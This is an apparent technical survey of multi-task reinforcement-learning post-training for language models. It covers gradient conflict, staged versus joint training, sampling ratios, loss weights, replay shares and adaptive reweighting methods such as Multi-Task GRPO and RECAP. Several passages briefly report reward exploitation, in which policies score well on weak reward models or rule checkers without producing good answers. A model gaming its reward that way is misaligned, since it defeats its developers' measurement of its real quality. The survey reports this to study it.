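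Researchers have found such conflicts in real runs. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the update directions for different abilities repeatedly had negative similarity during mixed RL. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the maths and chat gradients in Llama 3.1 8B conflicted and differed in size. A few slightly negative values are not much evidence of a problem, because two unrelated, noisy gradients with billions of components will have a similarity close to zero, and it will be negative about half the time.

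The calculation also covers only one step. Each update changes the policy that writes the next batch, so tasks can affect one another across steps, and *One Step, One Lead* (2026) tries to control this kind of interference. Transfer can also go one way. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes training a large model on science and coding problems together with agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Training on the science and coding problems improved its agentic work, but training on the agentic tasks neither helped nor harmed its performance on single-answer problems. Since $g_A \cdot g_B$ equals $g_B \cdot g_A$, a single-step account can't explain this difference. A plausible explanation is that agentic tasks require reasoning, but single-answer problems don't require agentic skills such as searching a code repository.

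### How much interference costs

*CARE-RL* (2026) measured transfer and interference by training Qwen3-4B on one domain at a time. Each score is the average over a domain's benchmarks. The last row shows the paper's method for reducing conflict, which covers all three domains.

| Training | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Maths only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
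| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instruction following only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Abilities without a reward lost at most 1.9 points, and instruction following rose by 2.0 after chat training. Abilities with a reward gained between 7 and 10 points. So in these runs, giving every domain a reward mainly helped the model learn more, since there was little loss to prevent.

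*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on maths. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the mixed model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The paper concludes that the gains outweigh the interference, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance more than 40% of the time. The result is better evidence that mixing did no serious harm to maths than that it helped.

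Papers that report larger interference usually compare the mixed model with specialists trained on one domain each, not with the model before RL. In *One Step, One Lead*, Qwen3-4B performed worse when trained on four domains together than when trained on them separately. *Modular Gradient Surgery* found that mixed runs trailed the best specialists whatever the proportions of maths and chat. Neither result means that the model lost an ability it had before, so the shortfall doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to preserve an ability.

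Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) found that mixed RL improved its image-and-text model on nearly all the tasks evaluated, but the developers struggled to match the results of training on each task alone. They suspected response length was a cause, because reasoning tasks encouraged longer responses while counting objects and locating them in a picture encouraged shorter ones. They also named reward exploitation and differences in task difficulty as possible causes, but had not yet established which mattered.

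### Abilities without a dependable reward

A reward protects an ability only as far as the score measures it. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s formatting task, a summary full of errors got the full reward if it had the right structure. Similarly, for instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words", Wang and colleagues' rule checker gave the full reward to a badly written summary if it was short enough. In their early experiments, the model got worse at producing answers that people would like.

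They dealt with this in their dedicated reasoning models by combining two scores. If $z$ is a response's score from a reward model, standardised within its group, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response obeys the instructions,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A response that follows its instructions gets a reward between 1 and 2, depending on its quality, and one that doesn't gets 0, however good it is otherwise. Scoring everything with the reward model instead would have caused other problems, since the result on the 2025 AIME fell by 2% when the researchers left maths prompts in the RLHF stage, where a reward model scored them.

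Microsoft AI audited its reward model and found that it gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of responses that broke the company's safety policy. A weighted sum of scores could therefore let good writing compensate for an unacceptable answer. For safety prompts, the developers gave the minimum reward to any response that broke the policy. For some other prompts, they counted less important scores only when all the responses in a group tied on the more important ones.

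*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit a reward model's weaknesses, especially if the reward model is smaller. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but still left substantial failures, so NVIDIA's developers built a larger one and trained it on more data. DeepSeek's developers wrote separate scoring criteria for each general prompt, which makes the judge's task more specific, though the judge can still make mistakes.

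The main limit of using rewards for preservation is that some abilities are hard to score reliably. A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a translation has kept an author's tone. If the available judge mostly rewards long and confident answers, adding writing prompts to the training may make the model's writing worse. A replay loss on good examples could be safer for such abilities.

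### All together or one after another?

The alternative to a mixed run is to train on each domain in turn. Wang and colleagues did this with models based on Qwen3, without a KL penalty, and tested them after every stage. The table shows the results for their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. ArenaHard measures chat quality, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

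| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Maths | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

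RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, the largest loss in the sequence. The researchers attributed the drop to the similarity between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model whose scoring conflicted with strict instructions. The next stage raised the score above its level before RLHF. After that, no stage lowered any score in the table by more than 2.3 points.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for the small losses: the model trains on its own responses, the rewards for different domains favour many of the same qualities, the prompts overlap little, and training covers general abilities before specialised ones. These explanations are reasonable, but the scores come from a single training sequence, so they can't show whether joint training on the same data would have worked better.

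The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that a well-chosen order reduces forgetting but doesn't remove it as the number of tasks grows. Its developers also moved instruction following before RLHF, an order that had given Wang and colleagues much worse results in a related model. This time, the RLHF stage used a different kind of reward model and hardly affected instruction following. The best order evidently depends on the model and its rewards. For three domains that didn't conflict (science questions, tool use and structured output), the developers trained on them together instead of in sequence.

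DeepSeek moved further towards joint training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training in stages, with RL for reasoning, then more SFT, then another RL stage that added helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* merged reasoning, agentic work and human preferences into one RL stage, which its developers say balanced the domains and avoided the forgetting common in staged training. NVIDIA similarly claims in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that simultaneous training is more stable, less open to reward exploitation and better overall than its earlier staged approach. Its evidence is that benchmark scores rose together during one run, but it has no staged run from the same starting model for comparison.

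*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 21 kinds of task at once and reports that training on a single kind caused "severe regressions" elsewhere, but it gives no figures. Software-repair tasks still had a separate stage, because their long, slow attempts would have held up the others, and the developers finished with a stage of RLHF alone. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one stage combined preference rewards with automatic checks, and the Super model then went through specialist training and distillation.

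These reports are good evidence of what large developers find workable, but controlled comparisons tell us more about joint training itself, and they don't consistently favour it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, measured how training on each new task changed accuracy on earlier ones, and used this to choose the order of tasks. For example, if training on maths after writing lowers the writing score by 5 points, while the opposite order lowers the maths score by 1, maths should come first. Across four domains, their method beat joint training by 6.2%, though it had the advantage of information about transfer between tasks that an ordinary mixed run doesn't use.

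*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* instead found that mixed runs generally produced better chat scores but worse maths scores than sequential ones. Training on chat before maths usually worked better than the reverse. In *CARE-RL*, Qwen3-4B learned instruction following, chat and maths in turn. Its instruction-following score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage, then fell to 36.9 after chat and 36.7 after maths, losing about a fifth of the gain.

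### Why the reports can disagree

"Sequential" training can mean training on a single task until everything else deteriorates, or it can mean following a planned sequence in which later stages repair earlier damage, which works better. This difference is why NVIDIA's severe regressions are compatible with the small losses reported by Wang and colleagues. The choice of domains also matters, since maths and programming reward many of the same habits, while a maths problem and a casual conversation call for very different responses.

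Sequential training also lets developers choose settings for each domain. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 12,000 tokens in RLHF, but raised the limit for maths from 24,000 to 40,000 during training. A mixed run with one limit may suit neither domain. Mixed runs may also have to wait for slow checks. In one of their programming setups, making the checks more parallel cut the time per batch from 1,172 seconds to 416. If sequential training gets better results, the reason may be better settings or more training per domain, not the order itself.

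Developers can also train mainly on one domain and keep a few tasks from the others. In a final RL stage for safety and style, Microsoft AI kept a small proportion of science and coding problems and allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. It found both measures important because performance on complex reasoning tasks otherwise declined slowly. This is the most direct report of rewarded tasks protecting existing abilities, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the extra problems from that of the longer limit. A slow decline is easy to miss in a short experiment, so the small losses in *CARE-RL* may understate what happens in a long final stage with only one kind of reward.

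## How are task ratios and loss weights chosen before training?

A developer who adds a second task to an RL run has to decide how often to draw examples from it (its sampling ratio) and how heavily each example counts (its loss weight). Most fix both before the run starts.

### Ratio against weight

Suppose task $k$ supplies a fraction $p_k$ of the examples, has loss weight $\lambda_k$, and produces an average gradient $g_k$ per example. The expected update is then

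$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] \propto \sum_k p_k\,\lambda_k\,g_k.$$

A task's sampling ratio and loss weight are interchangeable on average. Drawing 20% of examples from a task at weight 1 contributes as much to the average gradient as drawing 5% at weight 4, if the other tasks' contributions stay the same. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) accordingly multiplies each domain's expected reward by its sampling share in its objective for RL on several domains.

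But the second choice uses fewer examples, so the typical error in the task's contribution doubles. In return, the model generates only a quarter as many responses for that task.

That saving can be large. In the single-domain runs of *To Mix or To Merge*, 400 steps took 6,404 GPU-hours for coding and 1,141 for science, because responses differ in length and some rewards take longer to compute. At those rates, coding would use about 42% of the compute in the paper's mixed run while supplying 22% of the prompts. By a standard result from survey sampling, noise is lowest for a fixed amount of compute when each task is drawn in proportion to $\lambda_k p_k\sigma_k/\sqrt{h_k}$, where $\lambda_k p_k$ is the intended pull, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the task's single-example gradients and $h_k$ the compute per example. If coding and science had equal noise and equal intended pull, one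 would draw coding problems about 2.4 times less often than science problems and weight them 2.4 times as heavily. In practice, the noise is hard to know in advance and changes during training.

Pretraining experiments in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) varied both the data ratio and the loss weights. Changing the mix from seven parts general-knowledge data and one part maths to equal parts raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 28.6% to 54.9%. Adaptively reweighting the losses at a fixed data ratio had a smaller effect, adding 4.9 to 7.4 points at each ratio tested.

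Developers don't choose the average gradient $g_k$, and it varies a great deal between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, drawing equally from every task. In a mix of programming, number puzzles, maths and financial questions, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for maths, which means the gradient itself was up to nearly four times as long. In a mix of three maths datasets, simple arithmetic had squared norms up to 33 times larger than the others.

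Programming showed some of the smallest gains in reward, so its larger gradient does not appear to reflect how much the model had to learn from it. When the researchers sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Neither prompt length nor accuracy explained the differences in gradient size. Noise may account for some of the gap, since it increases a gradient's measured size. Even so, equal task shares clearly don't guarantee equal influence, and a developer can check this with little compute by measuring each task's gradient on a few batches before the run.

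### Proportional, uniform and tempered sampling

The simplest rule is to pour all the datasets together, so that each task's share is proportional to its size. Uniform sampling ignores size and gives every task the same share. Tempered sampling lies between them:

$$p_k = \frac{N_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j N_j^{1/T}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of prompts for task $k$. At $T=1$ this is proportional sampling, at $T=2$ the shares follow the square roots of the sizes, and as $T$ grows they approach uniform. For three datasets of 70,000, 20,000 and 10,000 prompts, the shares are:

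| Rule | 70,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional ($T=1$) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Square root ($T=2$) | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The sampling rule also determines how often each prompt is repeated. In a run that draws 100,000 prompts, proportional sampling goes through each dataset once, while uniform sampling goes through the smallest one 3.3 times and uses less than half of the largest. Raising a small task's loss weight instead would increase its influence on training without the extra repetition.

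*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared these rules in supervised training on many language tasks, and $T=2$ did best in most cases. It also tested proportional sampling with a cap, which counts any dataset larger than the cap as if it were the size of the cap. In the example, a cap of 30,000 would give sampling shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. For most tasks, results were best at a particular cap and worse when it was higher or lower.

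The choice of sampling method hardly matters when the datasets are of similar size. *To Mix or To Merge* simply combined its five RL datasets, which ranged from 10,229 to 22,056 prompts, so each made up between 12% and 25% of the total. The small interference it found is therefore little evidence that proportional sampling is safe for very unequal datasets. *MedVision* (2025) had 110,000 examples of detection in medical images and 5,500 for each of two other tasks. Proportional sampling would have drawn 91% of examples from detection, so *MedVision* used tempered sampling, including in a multi-task RL experiment. With $T=2$, detection's share would be 69%.

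All of these rules have the same weakness when used to preserve abilities. A dataset's size mostly reflects how easy its prompts were to collect, which has little to do with how much the ability matters or how quickly the model would lose it.

### Nominal and effective ratio in GRPO

GRPO gets no learning signal from the reward when all of a group's responses score the same, so the widely used variant described in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with differing scores. In a run with several tasks, the share of discarded groups usually differs between tasks, so the model learns from a different task ratio than the one the developer set.

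If a batch has 80 maths prompts and 20 instruction-following prompts, and half the maths groups but only 10% of the instruction groups are informative, then on average 40 maths groups and 2 instruction groups contribute. The nominal split of 80 to 20 becomes an effective split of about 95 to 5. Roughly one batch in eight would contain no informative instruction group. Discarding and resampling, as in *DAPO*, does not correct this imbalance, because a batch of 100 informative groups would still contain about 95 from maths.

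Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, saw this happen in runs on number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, a test in which the model infers a rule from examples. Far more ARC groups were uninformative, and ARC's share of the useful batch fell well below the intended share. A developer who knows each task's informative fraction can correct for this by dividing the task's intended share by that fraction. In the example above, that means drawing 44 maths prompts and 56 instruction prompts. About 22 maths groups and 5.6 instruction groups would then be informative, a split close to 80 to 20. The informative fractions change as the model learns, so Ramesh and colleagues re-estimate them throughout the run.

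Whether to make this correction depends on why the groups are uninformative. With eight responses per prompt, about 10% of groups are informative whether the success rate is 98.7% or 1.3%. A larger share may help if the model almost always fails, because the task is getting too little training. But if the model almost always succeeds, the ability is intact, and raising the task's effective share to 20% would use most of the extra compute on responses that provide no training signal.

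Counting informative groups is also only an approximation, because the size of the advantages varies between groups. With GRPO's usual normalisation, the mean absolute advantage in a group with success rate $s$ is $2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. This is 1 when half the responses are right, but about 0.66 when one in eight is right.

A text loss has no uninformative groups, so its influence relative to the reward can change during a run. If the informative share of maths groups falls from 50% to 25% and the code still averages over all groups, the reward's contribution to the update roughly halves. The text loss then has about twice as much influence relative to the reward, with its weight unchanged.

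Response length can distort the ratio further. The original GRPO averages the loss within each response, so long and short responses count equally. *DAPO* averages over tokens instead, and *HISPO* (2026) points out that this gives longer responses more of the total gradient. In *DAPO*'s formula, the average covers the responses to one prompt, so the balance between tasks need not change. But some training code may average over every token in a mixed batch. If maths responses have 4,000 tokens and instruction responses have 400, the 95-to-5 split then becomes 99.5 to 0.5. The new split describes how tokens are weighted, which doesn't translate exactly into gradient size. Wu and colleagues found no consistent relation between response length and the size of a task's gradient.

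### Choosing the mixture by trial runs

With two tasks, a developer can try a few ratios. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) did so with Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Each GRPO batch combined attempts to complete a chore with attempts rewarded for exploring. A ratio of five chore attempts to one exploration attempt gave a higher success rate than the other ratios or training on either kind alone. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) kept the total training data near 220,000 examples and varied the split between deductive problems and abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. A mix of 140,000 deductive and 60,000 abductive examples did best overall, and mixed training was more stable than training on one type. A larger abductive share improved abduction but could lower other scores. These results support mixing, but they measure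 how well the models learned the rewarded tasks, so they don't show what share would preserve an ability the model already had.

Five tasks can be mixed in 1,001 ways even if each task's share must be a multiple of 10%. In *MoDoMoDo*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to find a good mixture by fitting a formula to a small number of trial runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The five training datasets were COCO (finding objects in photographs), LISA (locating an object from an indirect description), GeoQAV (geometry), SAT (spatial relations) and ScienceQA (school science). They wanted a high average score on four benchmarks outside the training data, which covered charts, infographics, visual maths and general exam questions.

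They began with 11 trial runs: one on each dataset alone, one on each set of four in equal shares, and one on all five in equal shares. Each lasted up to 2,000 steps and ended early if a dataset ran out. They then used several rules of thumb to propose new mixtures from these results, and trained 20 more models. Finally they fitted a quadratic formula to the results,

$$\hat S(w) = a + b^\top w + w^\top C w,$$

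where $w$ is the list of five shares and $\hat S$ is the predicted score. The matrix $C$ lets the formula represent pairs of datasets that help or hinder each other, and a formula without it fitted badly. The researchers generated many candidate mixtures near those already tried, predicted their scores, and trained on the ten most promising. The scores on the outside benchmarks, in per cent, were:

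| Source of the mixtures | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trials | 11 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| Rules of thumb | 20 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| Fitted formula | 10 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

The model scored 30.6 before RL and 46.1 after training on all five datasets equally. The paper's headline gain of 5.24 points over that equal mixture came from a rule of thumb that gives a dataset a smaller share if leaving it out improved the score. Applied to the published scores, the rule yields about 25% SAT, 23% LISA, 20% GeoQAV, 19% ScienceQA and 13% COCO. The best mixture from the fitted formula gained 4.95 points. One of the initial trials, which dropped COCO and used the other four datasets equally, gained 5.37.

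These three results are too close to rank. With about 7,200 test questions, the choice of questions alone could produce a difference of around 0.8 points by chance, and the researchers trained only one model per mixture. The formula's lowest and median scores show that it did avoid poor mixtures. A higher maximum score would have been surprising, because a quadratic in five shares that sum to one has 15 free coefficients. The researchers fitted it to about 25 runs at a time and kept the best of five random splits.

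The search took 41 training runs, each on four A100 GPUs, and the first 31 came before the formula could be used. The rule of thumb needed only six runs, five that each left out one dataset and a final one. This difference matters for developers with larger models, because one GRPO run in *Look Before You Leap* took about 192 GPU-hours, so 31 such runs would take about 6,000.

Liang and colleagues' results also show that choosing a mixture by a target score can harm an ability the score leaves out, so developers need to include any ability they want to preserve. Before RL, the model's overlap score on LISA was 15.3. Training on ScienceQA alone reduced it to 2.8, while the equal mixture raised it to 47.8. But LISA was not among the four outside benchmarks used for the target score, and one of the ten mixtures from the fitted formula reduced the model's LISA score to 12.2.

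Other methods try to reduce the number of trials. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) trains on each task separately, ranks the tasks by the resulting scores, and combines the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. This assumes that tasks that are useful alone are also useful in a mixture. In *MoDoMoDo*, training on COCO alone gave a better score than training on LISA alone, yet removing COCO from the mixture helped far more than removing LISA. LISA's small dataset ran out early, which slightly biases the comparison against LISA.

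*FastMix* (2026) adjusts the mixture by gradient descent instead of training a separate model for each candidate mixture. In supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter maths model, its search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with about 116 for two methods based on trial runs. Those methods need less compute in pretraining, where the trial models can have as few as 10 million parameters. Fine-tuning has no equally small models to start from, and in RL, such small models would also rarely solve the tasks.

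### Is one per cent of old data enough?

Developers often keep the share of old data small, and the best-known support for this comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They did 1,500 supervised runs on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, fine-tuning them on twelve kinds of text such as emails, code and mathematics. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of each mixture. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, at the point where its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest. The results fitted the formula

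$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining text. The other constants depend on the domain. The formula predicted the loss to within about 0.5% on average. More new data increases forgetting, while a larger model or more replay reduces it.

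Bethune and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, a 1% share of pretraining text is enough and barely harms performance on the new task. With their fitted constants, setting $p = 0.01$ shrinks the middle term by about 96% for mathematics and 82% for code from GitHub, but only 51% for Wikipedia. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so training on it does less harm for replay to prevent. The constant $E$, about 0.05, stays the same whatever the share of pretraining text. The researchers think it comes from fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with.

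In one run, one per cent came to only about 600,000 tokens of text by the best checkpoint. But the text had to be varied, because when the researchers limited the supply and repeated it many times in longer runs, the model overfitted to it and forgot more.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay could also improve performance on the new task, especially when pretraining had contained little similar data, so a larger share may be worthwhile. In their small models, the best share improved performance as much as having up to 1.87 times as much new data. That share depended on the domain, and code tolerated less replay than maths or instruction following. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples is replay, training on the same new data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so 1% replay adds about 1% to the run and 50% doubles it.

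All of these experiments used supervised training, and the 1% figure may not carry over to RL. In supervised training, the old and new text share one loss, so 1% of the data is also 1% of the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}.$$

With an RL loss, a 1% share of auxiliary data does not determine how strongly that data affects training, because the effect also depends on the loss weight. InstructGPT's settings were far from 1% by any count.

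The 1% figure is even harder to apply to rewarded tasks. In a batch of 128 prompts, 1% is about one prompt. If only 10% of that task's groups are informative, the model gets a signal from the task about once every eight steps. A text loss would produce a gradient from every example.

Forgetting may also look different when researchers test abilities instead of measuring loss. *Replay on Demand* (2026), another study of supervised training, used a substitute corpus because Qwen's pretraining data are not public. Replay still reduced forgetting substantially, but loss on the substitute text tracked the decline in task performance less closely. A team that chooses its replay share based on loss on public web text could therefore choose a poor one.

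The closest test in RL comes from robotics. *ACCRUE* (2026) trained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks while storing some episodes from each finished one. Keeping 100 to 200 episodes per task, about 3% of the stored data, gave the best balance. Ten to 20 episodes were too few to preserve the old behaviour, but going from 100 to 200 already reduced performance. A separate test varied the number of old demonstrations kept during supervised fine-tuning. The RL-trained robot's final accuracy was 96.1% with all of them and 89.4% with 5%. For a language model, 1% is a reasonable share of text to try first, but a developer should test larger shares before relying on it.

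## Can the balance be adjusted during training?

Ratios and loss weights that suit the start of a run can be wrong a few hundred steps later. By then the model may have mastered one task while another has barely begun to improve. Several groups have therefore replaced fixed settings with rules that recalculate them during training from the model's results. Most wanted balanced progress on all the tasks in the run. Of the methods below, only Meta's RECAP is designed mainly to preserve existing abilities.

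### More prompts for weaker tasks

A simple rule gives a task more prompts the more often the model fails at it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, used such a rule for an 8-billion-parameter chemistry model that had already learned chemical notation and step-by-step reasoning through SFT. They measured the model's accuracy $s_t$ on each task $t$, then drew RL prompts from that task with probability

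$$p_t = \frac{(1-s_t)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{t'}(1-s_{t'})^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every task gets the same share of the prompts, and a larger $\alpha$ gives a larger share to the tasks the model does worse on. If the model gets 90%, 60% and 20% right on three tasks, they get about 8%, 31% and 62% of the prompts with $\alpha = 1$, and about 1%, 20% and 79% with $\alpha = 2$.

The researchers measured accuracy only once, before RL began, so the shares stayed fixed. Measuring it again every hundred steps or so and reapplying the same formula would adjust the shares during training.

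Compared with equal sampling over the same number of steps, the rule raised the score for retrosynthesis (working out what ingredients would produce a given molecule) from 0.33 to 0.39, for choosing reagents from 0.63 to 0.69, and for converting chemical names into structures from 0.43 to 0.49. None of the nine scores fell. The name-conversion test has only 100 molecules, so that gain is six molecules. The score for designing molecules from descriptions rose from 0.38 to 0.42 on a test of 3,300 questions, so that gain is harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

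The drawback for preservation is that the rule gives the least practice on the tasks the model does best. One task, predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, received no RL prompts. The formula would produce this if the model had answered every validation question correctly, but there were only 50 questions, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time would still answer all 50 correctly about one time in thirteen.

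Abilities with no reward of their own did not decline in this run. The average score for predicting molecular properties, which includes the HIV task, was 0.86 before RL and 0.87 after it. The developers also left a group of molecule-editing tasks out of RL, partly because they were slow to evaluate, and the score on those went from 0.41 to 0.42. However, the run also had a small KL penalty, and all the tasks were chemistry.

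### Raising the weight of the worst task

Ramesh and colleagues update the shares at every step. Multi-Task GRPO starts with an equal share $z_k$ for each task, draws a batch in those proportions and updates the model. It then records each task's average reward $J_k$ and its improvement $I_k$, which is how much the update changed that task's GRPO objective. These give a score $s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$, and the shares change according to

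$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big), \qquad z_k = \frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}}.$$

A task whose score is below the weighted average gets a larger share of the next batch. Suppose three tasks have equal shares and rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Ignoring improvement and setting $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to 1, one update changes their shares to 30%, 33% and 37%. The researchers applied the update with a version of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.025. This moves each $\xi_k$ by roughly 0.025 per step if the direction stays the same, however small the gap between tasks. After 40 steps, two tasks moving in opposite directions would differ in share by a factor of about seven.

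Methods from supervised learning usually raise the weight of whichever task has the highest loss. That doesn't work with GRPO because the advantages within each group average to zero, so the objective can be zero whether the model gets everything right or everything wrong. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use the reward itself. But when they used the reward alone, nearly all the weight went to the worst task, and the model got almost no practice on number puzzles for most of the run. They counter this with an improvement term, which gives less weight to a weak task that is already getting better. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the worst task.

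The task shares affect training only if the gradient reflects them, and uninformative groups can prevent that. In a run without the ratio-preserving sampler, the rule gave ARC an average share of about 80%, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the informative groups. To counter this, the sampler sets a quota of informative groups for each task and keeps drawing prompts until it fills the quotas or reaches a limit.

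The two main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B. One used three medium-difficulty tasks, which were number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC. The other used easy, medium and hard versions of each, making nine tasks. Accuracy on the worst task was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by 28 points in the three-task experiment and 16 in the nine-task one. The gain over DAPO, which fills its batches with informative groups from any task, was about 6 points in both.

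Most of the 28-point gain came from changes other than adapting the weights. In the three-task experiment, worst-task accuracy was 30.3% with GRPO, 52.6% with DAPO, 54.6% with the sampler and equal shares, and 58.8% with the full method. Adaptive shares therefore added about 4 points to the sampler's result, or about eight puzzles in a test of 200. Without the sampler, adaptive shares raised worst-task accuracy to 41.9% but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%.

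With nine tasks, setting $\lambda$ to 1.2 gave the best worst-task accuracy, 46.3%, but a larger $\lambda$ lowered average accuracy. With small values of $\lambda$, the model did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Training on one family of tasks after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model lost accuracy on earlier families as it moved on.

Multi-Task GRPO's gain over DAPO was larger in a more varied mixture. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths, ARC and science questions, reached 37.6% on its worst task with Multi-Task GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO. The result closest to showing that an ability was preserved comes from OLMo 3 7B, trained on questions from four sciences. Its accuracy on the worst subject rose and then fell before training ended with the other methods, but did not fall with Multi-Task GRPO. All of these abilities were in the training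 mixture, and Ramesh and colleagues leave tasks outside it to future work.

The extra sampling made each step about 10% slower than a DAPO step, but in the three-task experiment the method reached 50% on the worst task in 39 hours, while DAPO took 98 hours.

### How RECAP sets its weights

RECAP stands for replay-enhanced capability preservation. Phan and colleagues mix general material into a reasoning run and adjust the loss weights, leaving the sampling ratio alone. Each reward and each supervised loss counts as a separate objective. All weights are 1 for the first 20 steps. After that, the training code takes each objective's average loss over the latest 10 steps, $\mu_k$, its average over the 10 before those, $\tilde\mu_k$, and the spread of all 20 values, $\sigma_k$. It then computes

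$$c_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}},$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives. The temperature $T$, which the researchers set to 5, controls how far the weights can spread, and the weights always average 1.

The instability term $i$ gives more weight to unstable objectives. The convergence term $c$ raises the weight of objectives that are improving quickly and lowers the weight of those getting worse, although Phan and colleagues describe the method as favouring objectives that are slow to converge and unstable. If a loss has halved since the previous window, $c$ is 2. If it has stayed the same, $c$ is 1, and if it has doubled, $c$ is 0.5. The training curves fit this reading, since the reward for correct formatting, the easiest to learn, had the highest $c$ at first. Once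 an objective stops improving, $c$ settles near 1 and only $i$ makes much difference.

The weights also move very little. After about 100 steps, the formatting reward had $c$ near 1 and $i$ near 0, for a total of 1.0. The accuracy reward fluctuated more, with $i$ around 0.3, for a total of 1.3. With just these two objectives, the weights would be

$$\lambda_{\text{format}} = \frac{2e^{0.20}}{e^{0.20}+e^{0.26}} \approx 0.97, \qquad \lambda_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{2e^{0.26}}{e^{0.20}+e^{0.26}} \approx 1.03.$$

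Accuracy then counts about 6% more than formatting. The appendix instead describes the default as half of $c$ plus half of $i$, which would reduce the difference to 3%. By comparison, the MoDoMoDo runs described earlier used hand-set weights that counted accuracy twice as much as formatting.

### RECAP's results on the smaller model

In a smaller test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes images and text as input, with RL alone on tasks like those in MoDoMoDo. "Uniform" in the table means equal sampling with fixed weights, and the MoDoMoDo column shows results for a mixture chosen through trial runs.

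| Benchmark | Before RL | Uniform | MoDoMoDo | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (spatial relations) | 43.98 | 44.55 | 49.95 | 55.19 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 6.20 | 64.85 | 65.74 | 71.59 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 23.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
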